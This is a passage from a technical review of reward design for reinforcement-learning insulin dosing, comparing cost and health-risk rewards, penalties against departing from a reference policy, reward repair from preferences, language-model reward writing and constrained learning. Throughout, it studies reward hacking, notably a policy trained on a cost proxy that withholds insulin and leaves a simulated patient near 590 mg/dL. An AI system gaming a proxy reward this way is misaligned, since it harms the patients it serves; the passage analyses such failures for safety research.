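| Slight overdose | 44 units | 140, with one hour at 60 | −890 | −$15.62 |
| Untreated | none | 400 mg/dL all day | −16,200 | $0 |

Both rewards rank the steady day above the slight overdose because they penalize extra insulin and low glucose. The health reward ranks the untreated day last by a wide margin, while the cost reward ranks it first.

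The formula also helps explain Pan and colleagues' result. For a patient at the American Diabetes Association committee's limit of 4% of readings below 70, the lows would cost $540 a year, the price of 4.6 units of insulin a day. Any policy that gives this patient more than 4.6 extra units a day costs more overall, even if it prevents every low. Because the risk score also penalises high glucose, a policy that lowers the score further will often need more insulin, which earns no credit under the cost reward.

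### Cost as the proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same task but reversed the roles, making cost the proxy and health risk the true reward. The confusion may come from an inconsistency in the original paper. Its summary table lists minimising health risk as the glucose task's objective, but its text makes cost the true reward. Liu and colleagues later kept the reversed roles.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to imitate a PID controller, then used it as the reference policy and as the starting point for further training. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, over five training runs. Where training included a penalty for departing from the reference policy, the table gives the result for the best penalty strength.

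| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trained on cost alone | −599.0 |
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for choosing different doses in the same state | −73.4 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for visiting different states and doses | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Training on cost alone gave the patient a score of −599,000, eight times worse than under the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list 5,760 steps, or 20 days, as the length of a run in this environment. If that holds here, the score averages −104 per reading, which is Magni's score for a steady glucose of about 590 mg/dL. The policy had almost certainly saved money by withholding insulin. This could kill a real person with type 1 diabetes within days, but the simulated patient can survive it because 590 mg/dL is well below the level that ends a run.

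Cost had looked like a reasonable proxy under the reference policy because it was positively correlated with the true reward. This is probably because a PID controller gives more insulin when glucose is high, so spending rises when the patient is in more danger. But the danger causes the spending, so a policy that stops the insulin removes the spending and makes the danger worse. The sepsis records had a similar problem, because the sickest patients had received the most aggressive treatment.

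With the better of the two penalties, the policy closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and the one trained on the true reward, although its training never used the risk score. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the true reward. Liu and colleagues object that this is impossible in practice because the true reward is unknown.

The strength of this penalty matters a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven strengths, and only three produced a policy better than the reference. The weakest gave −164.0, and the strongest gave −113.3, even though a penalty that strong should have kept the policy where it started.

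### Why similar doses were not enough

The less successful penalty compares the two policies' doses one state at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues tried it with two standard measures of difference, and neither version produced a better policy than the reference at any strength.

Suppose the reference policy gives an average of 1 unit of insulin an hour and varies its doses somewhat at random, while the new policy gives 0.9 units. In any single state, the two ranges of doses overlap almost entirely, so the penalty is small. After a day, the patient has received 2.4 units less than under the reference policy. If one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, that leaves glucose up to 96 mg/dL higher.

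Once glucose is at the higher level, the penalty compares the new policy's dose with the dose the reference policy would give at that level. The two doses are again similar, so the penalty stays small. It does not depend on how glucose got there, or on how rarely the reference policy would have let it rise so far. Meanwhile, the new policy saves a little on insulin at every step.

The more successful penalty depends on how often each policy reaches a given state and dose. To compare those frequencies, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, called a *discriminator*, to tell the two policies' experiences apart. If it can easily recognise an experience as the new policy's, then the reference policy seldom produces it. Its output, d, estimates the logarithm of how many times more often the new policy has that experience. Training then uses an adjusted reward:

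R′ = R̃ − (λ / √χ²)·e^d

Here R̃ is the cost reward, λ is the penalty strength, and χ² is the measure of overall departure from the reference policy used in the theoretical bound. If the new policy has readings above 300 mg/dL with a certain dose twenty times as often as the reference policy, e^d is 20. The penalty for each of those steps is then twenty times the penalty for a step that is equally common under both policies. The new policy is therefore penalized heavily for letting glucose drift upwards, even if every dose on the way looked normal.

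Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a version that compared only states, not doses. It reached −54.7, better than the reference policy but worse than the full version. The theory predicts some weakness, because the guarantee for states alone holds only if the rewards do not depend on the action, and the cost of insulin depends on the dose.

### Training for the worst case

Laidlaw and colleagues' method still relies on the cost proxy near the reference policy. Liu and colleagues rely on it less, assuming only that the true reward has some correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. Many reward functions meet that condition, and Liu and colleagues' algorithm trains the policy to do as well as possible under whichever one gives it the lowest reward.

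They compared this approach with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and with a version of that method whose discriminator they had trained more thoroughly. The table's last column gives each policy's score on the least favourable reward function that has a correlation of 0.9 with cost. The reference policy scores 0 on that scale.

| Policy | Health reward (thousands) | Cost reward | Worst-case score |
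|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −79.7 | −117.8 | 0 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' method | −49.7 | −67.5 | −27.5 |
| The same, with a better discriminator | −48.3 | −59.6 | −8.8 |
| Worst-case training | −48.2 | −66.4 | −1.7 |

All three learned policies keep patients healthier and cost less than the reference. Better health and lower cost conflict only when treatment is already fairly good or when a policy starts to withhold insulin that the patient needs.

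On the actual health reward, worst-case training did no better than the older method with a better discriminator. It did better only in the last column, and even there its score was below zero. So for each learned policy, some reward function fits the assumed correlation and ranks the patient's original treatment higher. The better discriminator also increased training time from 7 hours to about 37.

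A designer who uses the method has to supply r. The results depend heavily on it:

| Assumed correlation r | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health reward (thousands) | −169.3 | −118.3 | −125.1 | −95.9 | −51.7 | −33.3 | −48.2 |

Liu and colleagues chose 0.9 because it gave the best worst-case score, which they could calculate without the true reward. That is a fairer test than using the true reward to pick the strength, though 0.8 produced the best policy. The −33.3 is also better than the −43.4 that Laidlaw and colleagues reached by training on health risk directly. Laidlaw and colleagues had presented their figure as an upper bound, but the policy behind it evidently had room to improve.

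Every assumed correlation up to 0.6 left the patient worse off than the reference policy, although lower values are meant to be more cautious. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low correlations to excessive caution. That explanation is incomplete, because a policy that copied the reference would have a worst-case score of 0. With r at 0.1, training started from the reference policy and ended with a worst-case score of −318. The algorithm failed at its own objective, so excessive caution was not the only problem and these policies were also badly trained.

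The discriminator may also be unable to recognise rare events, as Liu and colleagues warn. In the traffic task, it identified situations that the reference policy never reached, but in the glucose task it found none for any policy. This matters for insulin because severe hypoglycaemia is rare under any acceptable treatment, so a penalty that relies on the discriminator could miss the states in which a proxy is most likely to be wrong.

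### Would a clinician write such a reward?

No clinician would train a dosing policy on the cost proxy, because it treats a drug that keeps the patient alive only as an expense and ignores high glucose. Laidlaw and colleagues also say they tuned the training settings mainly to make sure that reward hacking would occur without a penalty. This is sensible for testing a safeguard against reward hacking, but it means that the −599.0 is very little evidence of how often or how badly a carefully designed reward would fail.

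Some serious reward designs also penalize insulin, but more mildly. Basu and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on the square of each dose, and the health reward above subtracts 10 points per unit. In both, the scores for glucose normally outweigh the insulin penalty. The cost experiment shows what could happen if a designer set the insulin penalty too high or left out the high-glucose penalty that balances it.

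Pan and colleagues' original version is more relevant to expert-designed rewards because its proxy belongs to the same family of clinical scores that Fox and colleagues and many others have used in earnest. The larger networks achieved what the score was meant to measure, without exploiting a bug or ending runs early. But the score left out the patient's budget, which no panel of clinicians could have supplied by rating glucose values or CGM records. A clinician who discussed treatment goals with the patient, as the American Diabetes Association committee recommends, might have learned about it.

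A serious objection to this reading is that cost is a doubtful choice of true reward. Many doctors would say that the larger networks gave better treatment, and that insurers and governments should worry about the bill. Pan and colleagues can answer that some patients use less insulin than they need because of its price, and they cite medical research on this. A policy that ignores price may be useless to someone who cannot pay for the recommended dose.

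But the cost formula does not represent that patient's interests well either. It gives its best score to a patient who survives without insulin, and it leaves out the later costs of complications from high glucose. If it included those costs, the extra insulin might well pay for itself.

Whether the larger networks' doses count as an improvement on both rewards depends on the price of insulin. If insulin were free, they would, because emergency visits would be the only remaining cost and, by Pan and colleagues' account, the larger networks made those visits less likely. Pan and colleagues also do not compare the networks with a patient's existing treatment, so their result does not establish reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues later defined it.

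Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid the dispute by treating health and cost as alternative objectives, either of which a person might want a policy to follow, and this seems the most reasonable interpretation. A policy trained on one can do badly on the other, although a higher bill is a much smaller harm than three weeks at 590 mg/dL. Most patients would probably want a combination, such as the lowest risk achievable within a monthly budget. None of these experiments tested such a reward, and in all of them researchers chose the true reward without asking patients or clinicians.

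## Learning or correcting the reward from expert judgements

A diabetes specialist can compare two treatment records and judge which patient did better, even though few clinicians could write down a reward function. Researchers can turn such comparisons into a reward. They can also ask a patient to mark the good and bad stretches of a single record, or infer from past prescriptions what doctors seem to have been aiming for. Expert time is expensive, so experiments with these methods often use a formula or a language model in place of the expert.

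### From comparisons to a reward

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in total reward into the probability that an expert prefers one record to another:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

R(A) is the total reward for record A. If both records have the same total, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's total is one point higher, and to 99% if it is five points higher. Training adjusts the reward function to make the expert's actual choices as probable as possible.

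This formula uses only the totals, so if an expert rejects a week of treatment because of one bad night, the comparison does not identify that night. The learner must infer it from many other comparisons.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the reward that a designer has already written and learn only a correction to it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, also needs a reference policy. It repeats four steps:

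1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy, and record the results.
3. Ask an expert to compare records in pairs, one from each policy.
4. Fit a correction, g, to all the comparisons so far, add it to the original reward and start again.

The correction is a neural network that assigns a number to each step, based on the state, the dose and the next state. Training minimises a loss with three parts:

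L(g) = L_pref + λ₁·L⁺ + λ₂·L⁻

- L_pref is the Bradley–Terry loss: minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the repaired reward gives to the expert's choices.
- L⁺ covers the pairs that the original reward ranked as the expert did. It is the average of g(A)² + g(B)², where g(A) is the total correction for record A, so it discourages changes where the reward was already right.
- L⁻ covers the pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly. It is the average of g² for the preferred record only, so the cheapest way to fix the ranking is to lower the score of the rejected record.
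- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two parts. Both equal 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so they fade as comparisons accumulate.

(The paper prints L_pref without its minus sign. Taken literally, that version would fit the expert's choices as badly as possible.)

For example, the cost reward from the mismatch experiments assigns −12.80 to a day of steady glucose with 40 units of insulin and 0 to a day without treatment, but an expert would prefer the steady day. A correction of −20 to the untreated day reverses the ranking and gives the expert's choice a probability of 99.9%. Adding 20 to the steady day would fit the choice equally well, but L⁻ would then be 400 for this pair instead of 0.

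Lowering the bad score matters because raising the good one trains the next policy to copy the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this in a small grid world where an agent had to water tomatoes. Without L⁺ and L⁻, the agent learned to visit the few tomatoes the reference policy watered and did not explore the rest.

For insulin dosing, they used cost as the proxy and health risk as the true reward, as Laidlaw and colleagues had done. Their reference policy was a network that imitated a few demonstrations by a PID controller. They cut each 20-day run into three segments of 1,920 readings, nearly a week each. Every round compared each of 39 records from one policy with each of 39 from the other, for 1,521 comparisons.

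The results appear only as graphs. The repaired reward produced a policy that was better than the reference policy and at least as good as every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. This policy also beat the one produced by keeping the cost reward and penalising departures from the reference policy, even though the researchers had used the true reward to choose the form and strength of that penalty. Over nine repetitions, repair was significantly better in at least one round than each alternative that learned from comparisons.

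A proof covers part of this result. If the policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy, so it is not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The proof assumes that the expert never makes a mistake and compares every record the two policies could produce, and neither assumption would hold in a clinic.

### When training continues for longer

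To test whether a repaired reward still works after the repair is finished, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report in an appendix that they trained new policies on it from different random starts. With the usual amount of training, the glucose policies came close to the best achievable true reward, but their performance eventually got worse when training continued for much longer. The traffic and pandemic policies held steady or improved in the same test.

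The likely reason is that the comparisons covered only policies trained for a fixed time. Longer training can produce ways of dosing that nobody has compared, and the neural network's correction for them is extrapolated. The proof does not cover longer training either, because it applies only to the policy in the final comparison.

Karwowski and colleagues describe this pattern, in which training on an imperfect proxy first helps and then hurts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training any new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair, which is reasonable if the network and simulator stay the same. A developer who changes the learning rate or the network would not know how many steps are equivalent, and could find out only by measuring the true reward or by asking experts to compare the new policy's records.

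### Comparing imagined records

Reward repair needs a simulator because step 2 produces records of bad treatment as well as good. EARS (Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification) learns a reward without any treatment records. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues introduced it in the 2026 paper that contains the cost and health formulas.

First, two copies of a language model play the stakeholder and a facilitator in a structured conversation. This produces a small set of measurable features, a short program to compute each one, and an estimated range for each feature's total over a whole run. The reward will be a weighted sum of these features.

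The second stage finds the weights. The algorithm generates many imagined records, each a list of feature totals drawn at random from the estimated ranges. It then selects a pair that differs in at most two features and whose ranking varies most across the plausible sets of weights. A labeller chooses the better record, and the algorithm updates the weights.

In an invented example, one 20-day record has 40 low readings and 900 high ones, and another has 10 low and 1,500 high. A labeller who prefers the second record accepts 600 extra high readings to avoid 30 low ones. To match that preference, the reward must penalize a low reading more than 20 times as much as a high one. Each answer rules out some of the remaining weights.

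Because the algorithm draws the features independently, it can also produce impossible records, such as 20 days of perfect glucose without insulin in a person with type 1 diabetes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether experts could judge such records sensibly.

In the most practical test, Google's language model Gemini 3 did the labelling. It read a written description of the objective and answered each question three times, and the majority answer was used. Another language model had written the description from a summary of the true formula, to imitate what a careful person might provide. For the health reward, the described goals are to keep glucose in a healthy range, use no more insulin than necessary and, above all, avoid deaths. A model that had seen the formula itself wrote a more detailed version. The table compares EARS with a language model that read the same description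 and wrote the reward directly.

| True reward | Description | Reward written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health risk | Realistic | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Health risk | Detailed | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Cost | Realistic | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Cost | Detailed | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The scores measure how far two rewards agree when they rank the same 500 simulated records:

agreement = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

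The measure is a form of Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, a reward that scores 0.85 orders 92.5% of the pairs correctly and one that scores 0.27 orders 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each figure is an average of three repetitions. The 0.27 has a standard error of 0.29, so the directly written rewards varied greatly in quality, and the size of EARS's advantage is uncertain. In one of the traffic tasks, the reward EARS learned barely agreed with the true reward.

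The cost results illustrate that a learned reward can only be as good as the preferences it is learned from. For the cost reward, the labeller was told to accept higher glucose whenever treating it would cost more than it saved. EARS reproduced this objective faithfully, although the objective ranks an untreated patient above a well-treated one.

### Why high agreement does not rule out gaming

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train any policy on the rewards that EARS produced. They explain that training in these environments takes substantial resources, and argue that a measure based on all the records is stronger than one based only on the highest-ranked records. Using all the records is better for describing the reward as a whole, but training pushes a policy toward whatever scores highest, so errors among the highest scores matter far more than errors in the middle.

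Suppose a learned reward orders 499 of the 500 records perfectly but ranks the worst one first. That reverses 499 of the 124,750 pairs, and the agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, is still 0.992. A policy that could reproduce the top-ranked record would give the worst treatment in the collection.

The records also make the test easier because they came from policies at different stages of training on the true reward, none of which had been trained to exploit the learned reward. The GRI's correlation with clinicians' rankings has the same limitation.

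The true formula needs individual readings, which imagined records lack. For the experiments where the formula supplied the preferences, the researchers therefore fitted a substitute that scores feature totals, using the same 500 records on which they later measured agreement. This may have inflated the agreement in those experiments, including the 0.74 for the health reward. It does not affect the 0.85, because Gemini 3 supplied those labels.

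### Rewards that a language model writes

*MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) also uses language models to design rewards, for sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis but not for diabetes. The language model selects important measurements from a statistical summary of patient records and writes several candidate rewards as code. A program then chooses among them by how well they track survival, avoid relying on old measurements and favour efficient treatment. Clinicians check the chosen measurements and the reasons for choosing them.

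Each reward is the change in a health score, Φ, minus a charge for the intensity of treatment. With a discount factor γ, the changes over T steps add up to

γᵀ·Φ(end) − Φ(start)

The starting score is the same for every policy, so policies can differ only in the final health score and the penalty for treatment. In an insulin problem with five-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the final score would keep less than 6% of its weight after one day. The treatment penalty would then dominate, and a policy could score well by withholding insulin. Xu and colleagues also shrink the health score over time to discourage long hospital stays, which would make this worse. Their own tasks use hourly steps, so the final score loses weight more slowly.

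The sepsis policy's reported score was −12.4, compared with −54.5 for the clinicians in the records. Both scores use a reward from another language model, DeepSeek-R1. The large gain therefore shows that the policy did well by that model's criteria for good care, which may or may not match those of doctors.

### Sketching what a patient wants

People with type 1 diabetes have years of experience with their own treatment, and their priorities may differ from their doctor's. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) introduces PAINT, a method designed to let patients adjust a dosing policy without knowing how it works.

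The patient looks at past glucose, insulin and meals and draws a line underneath, high where treatment was close to what they want and low where it was not. The line gives every reading a label between −1 and +1. A neural network learns to predict the labels and then applies them to the rest of the patient's records. Meanwhile, offline reinforcement learning, which uses stored records and does not try actions on the patient, trains a starting policy on Magni's risk function. A final round of training adjusts that policy to maximise

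λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − π₀(s))²

Here π(s) is the new policy's dose in state s, π₀(s) is the starting policy's dose, and Q is the expected return under the patient's labels. The patient sets λ with a slider. A higher λ gives more weight to their wishes and less to staying near the starting policy.

Emerson and colleagues call the starting policy "verifiably safe", but its safety depends on Magni's function and the simulator used to train it. The squared term compares doses one state at a time, as did the penalties that failed in Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose experiment. PAINT may therefore protect a patient less well than we would expect from the formula when λ is high.

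In the experiments, the labels came from formulas, not from lines drawn by patients. The formulas labelled 10,000 readings, about three weeks of data, from each of three virtual patients: an adult, an adolescent and a child. The table shows the total Magni risk (lower is better) in ten-day tests. For comparison, the researchers adjusted the glucose target of a PID controller to serve the same goals.

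| Patient's goal | PID controller | PAINT |
|---|---|---|
| More time in range | 34,489 | 24,180 |
| Less time below 70 mg/dL | 23,320 | 23,420 |
| Less variable glucose | 25,220 | 21,480 |
| No goal | 20,730 | 20,680 |

Across the three goals, PAINT's average risk was about 17% lower than the PID controller's (the abstract gives 15%). But for every goal, PAINT's risk was higher than when the patient expressed no goal. A patient might well accept some extra risk to meet their goal, but they should know about it.

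How the patient expresses a goal also matters. Labels that favoured glucose near 125 mg/dL raised time in range by 3.8 percentage points and lowered the total risk to 17,560, below the figure for no goal. The labels behind the result in the table simply favoured more insulin. They raised time in range by 6.4 points but increased the risk to 24,180, a milder form of the problem in the breakfast example.

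One of the label formulas is meant to penalise both large swings and low glucose, but it cannot do both. It gives the squared distance from average glucose for readings above 70 mg/dL and 0 for all others, so as printed it rewards swings. Adding a minus sign would penalise swings but give low readings the best possible label. The trained policy did make glucose less variable, so the experiment probably used a different formula.

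### When the policy does not follow the labels

Two further tests used labels on doses to represent a patient's practical knowledge. In the first, the labels favoured extra insulin in the two hours before regular meals. Time in range after meals rose from 33% to 44%, and risk fell, but the policy gave the extra insulin after meals instead of before them. Emerson and colleagues suggest that doses before meals varied too little in the stored records for the policy to learn from them. The patient got a better result but not the timing they had asked for, which might later surprise them.

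The second test concerned "compression lows", false low readings that occur when someone lies on their sensor. A controller that acts on them reduces insulin when it should not. The labels favoured more insulin whenever the reading changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes. The policy's dose after such events rose by a third, and glucose became slightly less variable. But a genuine fall that fast would get the same label, when extra insulin would be dangerous. The formula used only the size of the change, whereas a real patient could tell the difference by remembering how they slept or doing a finger-prick test.

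Emerson and colleagues also reversed some of the labels to imitate mistakes. Performance remained good with 80% of the labels reversed and became significantly worse only when all of them were reversed. This is reassuring for safety, as they say, but it also suggests that the labels had limited influence. A network that minimises squared error learns the average label, which is −0.6 times the correct one when 80% are reversed. A policy that followed such a reward would move away from the patient's goal. The good results probably came from the stored records and the starting policy. Emerson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they credit the conservatism of offline learning.

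### Inferring a reward from treatment records

Doctors express judgements every time they prescribe, and hospitals already record these prescriptions. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain such behaviour. A common version assumes that doctors choose treatment a in state s with a probability proportional to e^Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the expected return from that choice. It then searches for the reward that makes the recorded prescriptions most likely. Bayesian versions combine this likelihood with prior beliefs about the reward.

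Asoh, Shiro and colleagues first based rewards on doctors' opinions, then used a Bayesian method to infer them from diabetes treatment records, according to the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications* (2021). They reported the second approach in *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment* (2013). They called their results preliminary and still wanted to model differences between doctors and between patients.

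According to a summary on the website AI-Scholar, the analysis divided glucose control into normal, medium and severe states and favoured moving patients to the medium state, although specialists aim for normal. The summary treats this as a strength of the method, which can uncover goals that are hard to state. Doctors may have been avoiding the risk of low glucose, but habit could produce the same result.

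Suppose doctors see patients in the medium state 100 times, leaving treatment unchanged 80 times and intensifying it 20 times. Under the formula above, the expected return must be ln(80/20), or 1.39, higher for leaving treatment unchanged than for intensifying it. The algorithm gets the same number whether the doctors feared low glucose, had no time to discuss a change or had patients who refused more injections. Unless the records include these reasons, all of them will count as medical goals in the inferred reward. A policy trained on it would hold back more intensive treatment even from a patient who wanted it and could have it safely.

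Yu, Liu and Zhao, in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, make the underlying assumption explicit by describing their intensive-care records as "presumably optimal". If the records come from a period when doctors pursued an unwise target, the learned reward will favour that target. Records also contain few extreme situations, so they provide little information about how much worse an hour at 30 mg/dL is than an hour at 50.

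An inferred reward may be more useful as a description of current practice than as a training objective. Doctors could review the trade-offs it implies and decide which they would defend. Ireddy and Kovalchuk similarly used the method to study how real doctors evaluate a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes, though they did not study dosing.

### What a formula leaves out when it replaces a clinician

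In the glucose tests of reward repair, the same health formula labelled the comparisons and scored the trained policy. A good score therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a known formula from comparisons, but not that clinicians' comparisons would lead to a safe policy or that the formula describes what clinicians want. The tests of EARS and PAINT have the same limitation, because formulas or a language model supplied all the preference labels.

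A formula is also far more consistent than a person. Under the health reward, one extra unit of insulin lowers the total by 10 points. If the experiment applied the Bradley–Terry formula to unscaled totals, a 10-point difference would give the better record a 99.995% chance of being preferred. No clinician could so reliably detect a difference of one unit in a week of treatment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested noisier labels only in the grid world, where doubling the noise made the results worse.

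The simulated labeller also used a discount factor of 0.99 per reading, so about 94% of the weight fell on the first day of each nearly week-long segment. But a clinician would probably take a severe low on the fifth night as seriously as one on the first.

People may also judge the decisions as well as the outcome. For example, two patients might eat the same dessert without announcing it. The first took the correct bolus, and her glucose goes high. The second took far too much insulin, and the dessert happens to keep him in range. A formula that adds up glucose scores would rate the second record higher, while a clinician who sees the doses would prefer the first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which this kind of judgement matched people's choices better than sums of rewards did. Their proof assumes such judgements, but their experiments use sums because the alternative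 was too hard to calculate.

Real experts also disagree. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the opinions of several trainers, who mark doses as right or wrong. This feedback changes the policy directly and leaves the reward as it is. If C is the probability that a trainer is right, and Δ is the number of times they approved a dose minus the times they rejected it, the algorithm multiplies the weight of that dose by

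(C / (1 − C))^Δ

Two approvals multiply the weight by 16 if the trainer is right 80% of the time, but reduce it to less than a fifth if the trainer is right 30% of the time, because that trainer is usually wrong. The algorithm estimates C as feedback arrives and requests it for the doses it is least certain about. In simulations, this raised average time in range during training from 61% to 89% for an adult and from 37% to 54% for a child.

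The four trainers in this experiment were also simulated. They gave noisy versions of advice from a policy trained on the simulator's reward, so their feedback could speed up learning but could not reveal a fault in that reward. Erskine and colleagues plan to collect human feedback.

The method also treats disagreement as error. The clinicians behind GRADE and those behind the GRI weighed high glucose against low very differently, but neither group was simply unreliable. If most trainers worried about high glucose, the algorithm could learn to discount a careful doctor who worried about low glucose, even when the patient lives alone and shares that worry.

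Experts could feasibly provide this many comparisons, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered collecting them prohibitively expensive. At one minute each, the 1,521 comparisons in a round would take about 25 hours, which a group of clinicians could share. The GRI study collected the equivalent of about 9,900 pairwise comparisons, enough for six rounds. However, its clinicians ranked glucose records from ordinary care, and only once. For reward repair, they would have to return after every round to judge records from the newest policy, preferably with the doses visible.

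## Limits on behaviour set outside the reward

A learned reward is still a single score, so a policy can make up for low glucose by doing well at something else. A designer can instead take the worst dangers out of the score and set limits on them. For example, the reward might count only time in range, while a separate rule limits time below 70 mg/dL to under 4%. A policy that leaves glucose below 70 mg/dL for 6% of the day breaks that rule, no matter how well it controls glucose for the rest of the day.

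Researchers call this approach *constrained reinforcement learning*. Each step has a *cost* as well as a reward, and training looks for the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays within a limit, d. For the 4% rule, the cost is 1 for each reading below 70 mg/dL and 0 for any other. With 288 readings a day, d is 11.5. A common method maximises

return − λ·(total cost − d)

and adjusts λ as it goes. While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises, and once the policy is within the limit, λ falls towards zero. In effect λ is a penalty for each low reading, but the designer chooses only d and the algorithm finds the penalty. Emerson and colleagues also describe PAINT as "safety-constrained", but its adjustable restriction works more like an ordinary penalty.

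### Tuning a bolus calculator

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, applied a limit to the sum that many people with type 1 diabetes do before eating:

dose = (glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrate / CR

Suppose glucose is 50 mg/dL above target before a meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrate. A carbohydrate ratio (CR) of 10 and a correction factor (CF) of 12.5, which were close to ideal for the simulated patient, give a dose of 10 units of insulin. A CR of 8.5 and a CF of 10, which often caused hypoglycaemia, give 12 units.

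The patient, adult #003 in the UVA/Padova simulator, ate three meals a day of random size at random times. An imagined doctor supplied a starting range of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. Each day the program drew one pair of values from this range and recorded the glucose that followed. It then chose among 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area.

The main reward, with g as glucose in mmol/L, was

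- below 6: −(g − 6)² / 5
- 6 or above: −(g − 6)² / 10

Six mmol/L is 108 mg/dL, so a reading below that level gets twice the penalty of one equally far above it. A second measure kept the first line and gave 0 to everything else, so high glucose could not affect it. The limit applied to this second measure, L:

Pr(L(new range) ≥ L(doctor's range)) ≥ 0.95

The probability refers to the data, which might be misleading by chance. In a statement from UMass Amherst, Thomas gave the instruction to the machine as "don't make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia."

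### When the algorithm returns no solution

The algorithm works in four steps:

1. Average the low-glucose measure over all the recorded days, and calculate the highest value that the true average for the doctor's range could plausibly have.
2. For each of the 27 candidates, take the days whose settings happened to fall inside it, and calculate the lowest value that its true average could plausibly have.
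3. Discard every candidate whose lowest plausible value is worse than the doctor's highest.
4. From any that remain, return the one with the best estimated main reward. If none remain, return "No Solution Found" and leave the doctor's range in place.

With few data, the plausible values are so spread out that every candidate fails. After 28 days, only about seven fall inside any one candidate. The algorithm also makes 28 estimates from the same data, so it allows each of them only a 0.18% chance of error. To pass, a candidate's average would have to beat the doctor's by about 2.4 times the typical day-to-day variation. After 180 days, 0.7 times would be enough. (These figures assume equal variation under both ranges and leave out a technique that Thomas and colleagues used to reduce noise.)

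For comparison, Thomas and colleagues ran an ordinary algorithm that chose the candidate with the best estimated main reward and skipped the safety test. It always changed the treatment, and with little data it often made hypoglycaemia worse. It needed about 75 days of data to avoid this at least 95% of the time. The constrained algorithm did not make hypoglycaemia worse in any of 200 trials. It occasionally found a solution after one month, frequently after 100 to 150 days, and almost always by 180 days. The safety test therefore delayed improvements by roughly one to two and a half months. Both algorithms used the same doctor-set range, which included harmful settings, so the range does not explain the constrained algorithm's safety.

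This is good evidence that a limit protects patients from noisy estimates, but weaker evidence that it prevents gaming. The ordinary algorithm mostly stopped causing harm once it had more data, even though its reward had not changed, so the harm came from poor estimates of the settings rather than from exploiting the reward. Still, the safety test never uses the main reward, so it would reject a harmful candidate even if that reward were badly wrong.

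The 95% guarantee is approximate because the test assumes that averages follow a bell curve. Without the noise-reduction technique, the algorithm sometimes increased hypoglycaemia, though in well under 5% of trials. The version published in *Science* in 2019, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, presents the experiment as a proof of principle. The group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people, according to Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors*.

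### Constraints that fail on new patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed to find out whether a limit learned on one patient holds for others. It simulates type 1 diabetes and type 2 with and without a pump. Every five minutes, the policy can recommend a bolus, a meal or both, while basal insulin stays fixed. The simulator itself rejects any bolus when glucose is below 70 mg/dL or the last bolus was less than an hour ago.

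The cost of a steady reading b is 0.35 times the sum of these terms:

- below 70: 3 × (70 − b) / 20
- below 54: 10 × ((54 − b) / 20)²
- above 180: (b − 180) / 50
- above 250: 4 × ((b − 250) / 50)²

Two smaller terms penalise glucose that is falling fast, or rising when already above 160 mg/dL. The penalty is 1.19 for a steady reading of 50 mg/dL and 1.20 for one of 280 mg/dL.

The reward uses the same danger formula, without the factor of 0.35. A simple model forecasts the next two hours twice, with the recommended action and without it, and the reward is how much the action reduces the danger. The policy also earns up to 0.2 points for taking no action when glucose is good, and loses small amounts for insulin, meals, frequent actions and failing to respond to high glucose.

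This reward could favour letting glucose climb before giving a bolus, because lowering the forecast from 300 to 250 mg/dL removes 5 points of danger per reading, while lowering it from 230 to 180 removes only 1. The cost discourages this because it counts the patient's actual high readings. Kwon and colleagues report no such behaviour, and found that policies with higher rewards generally had more time in range.

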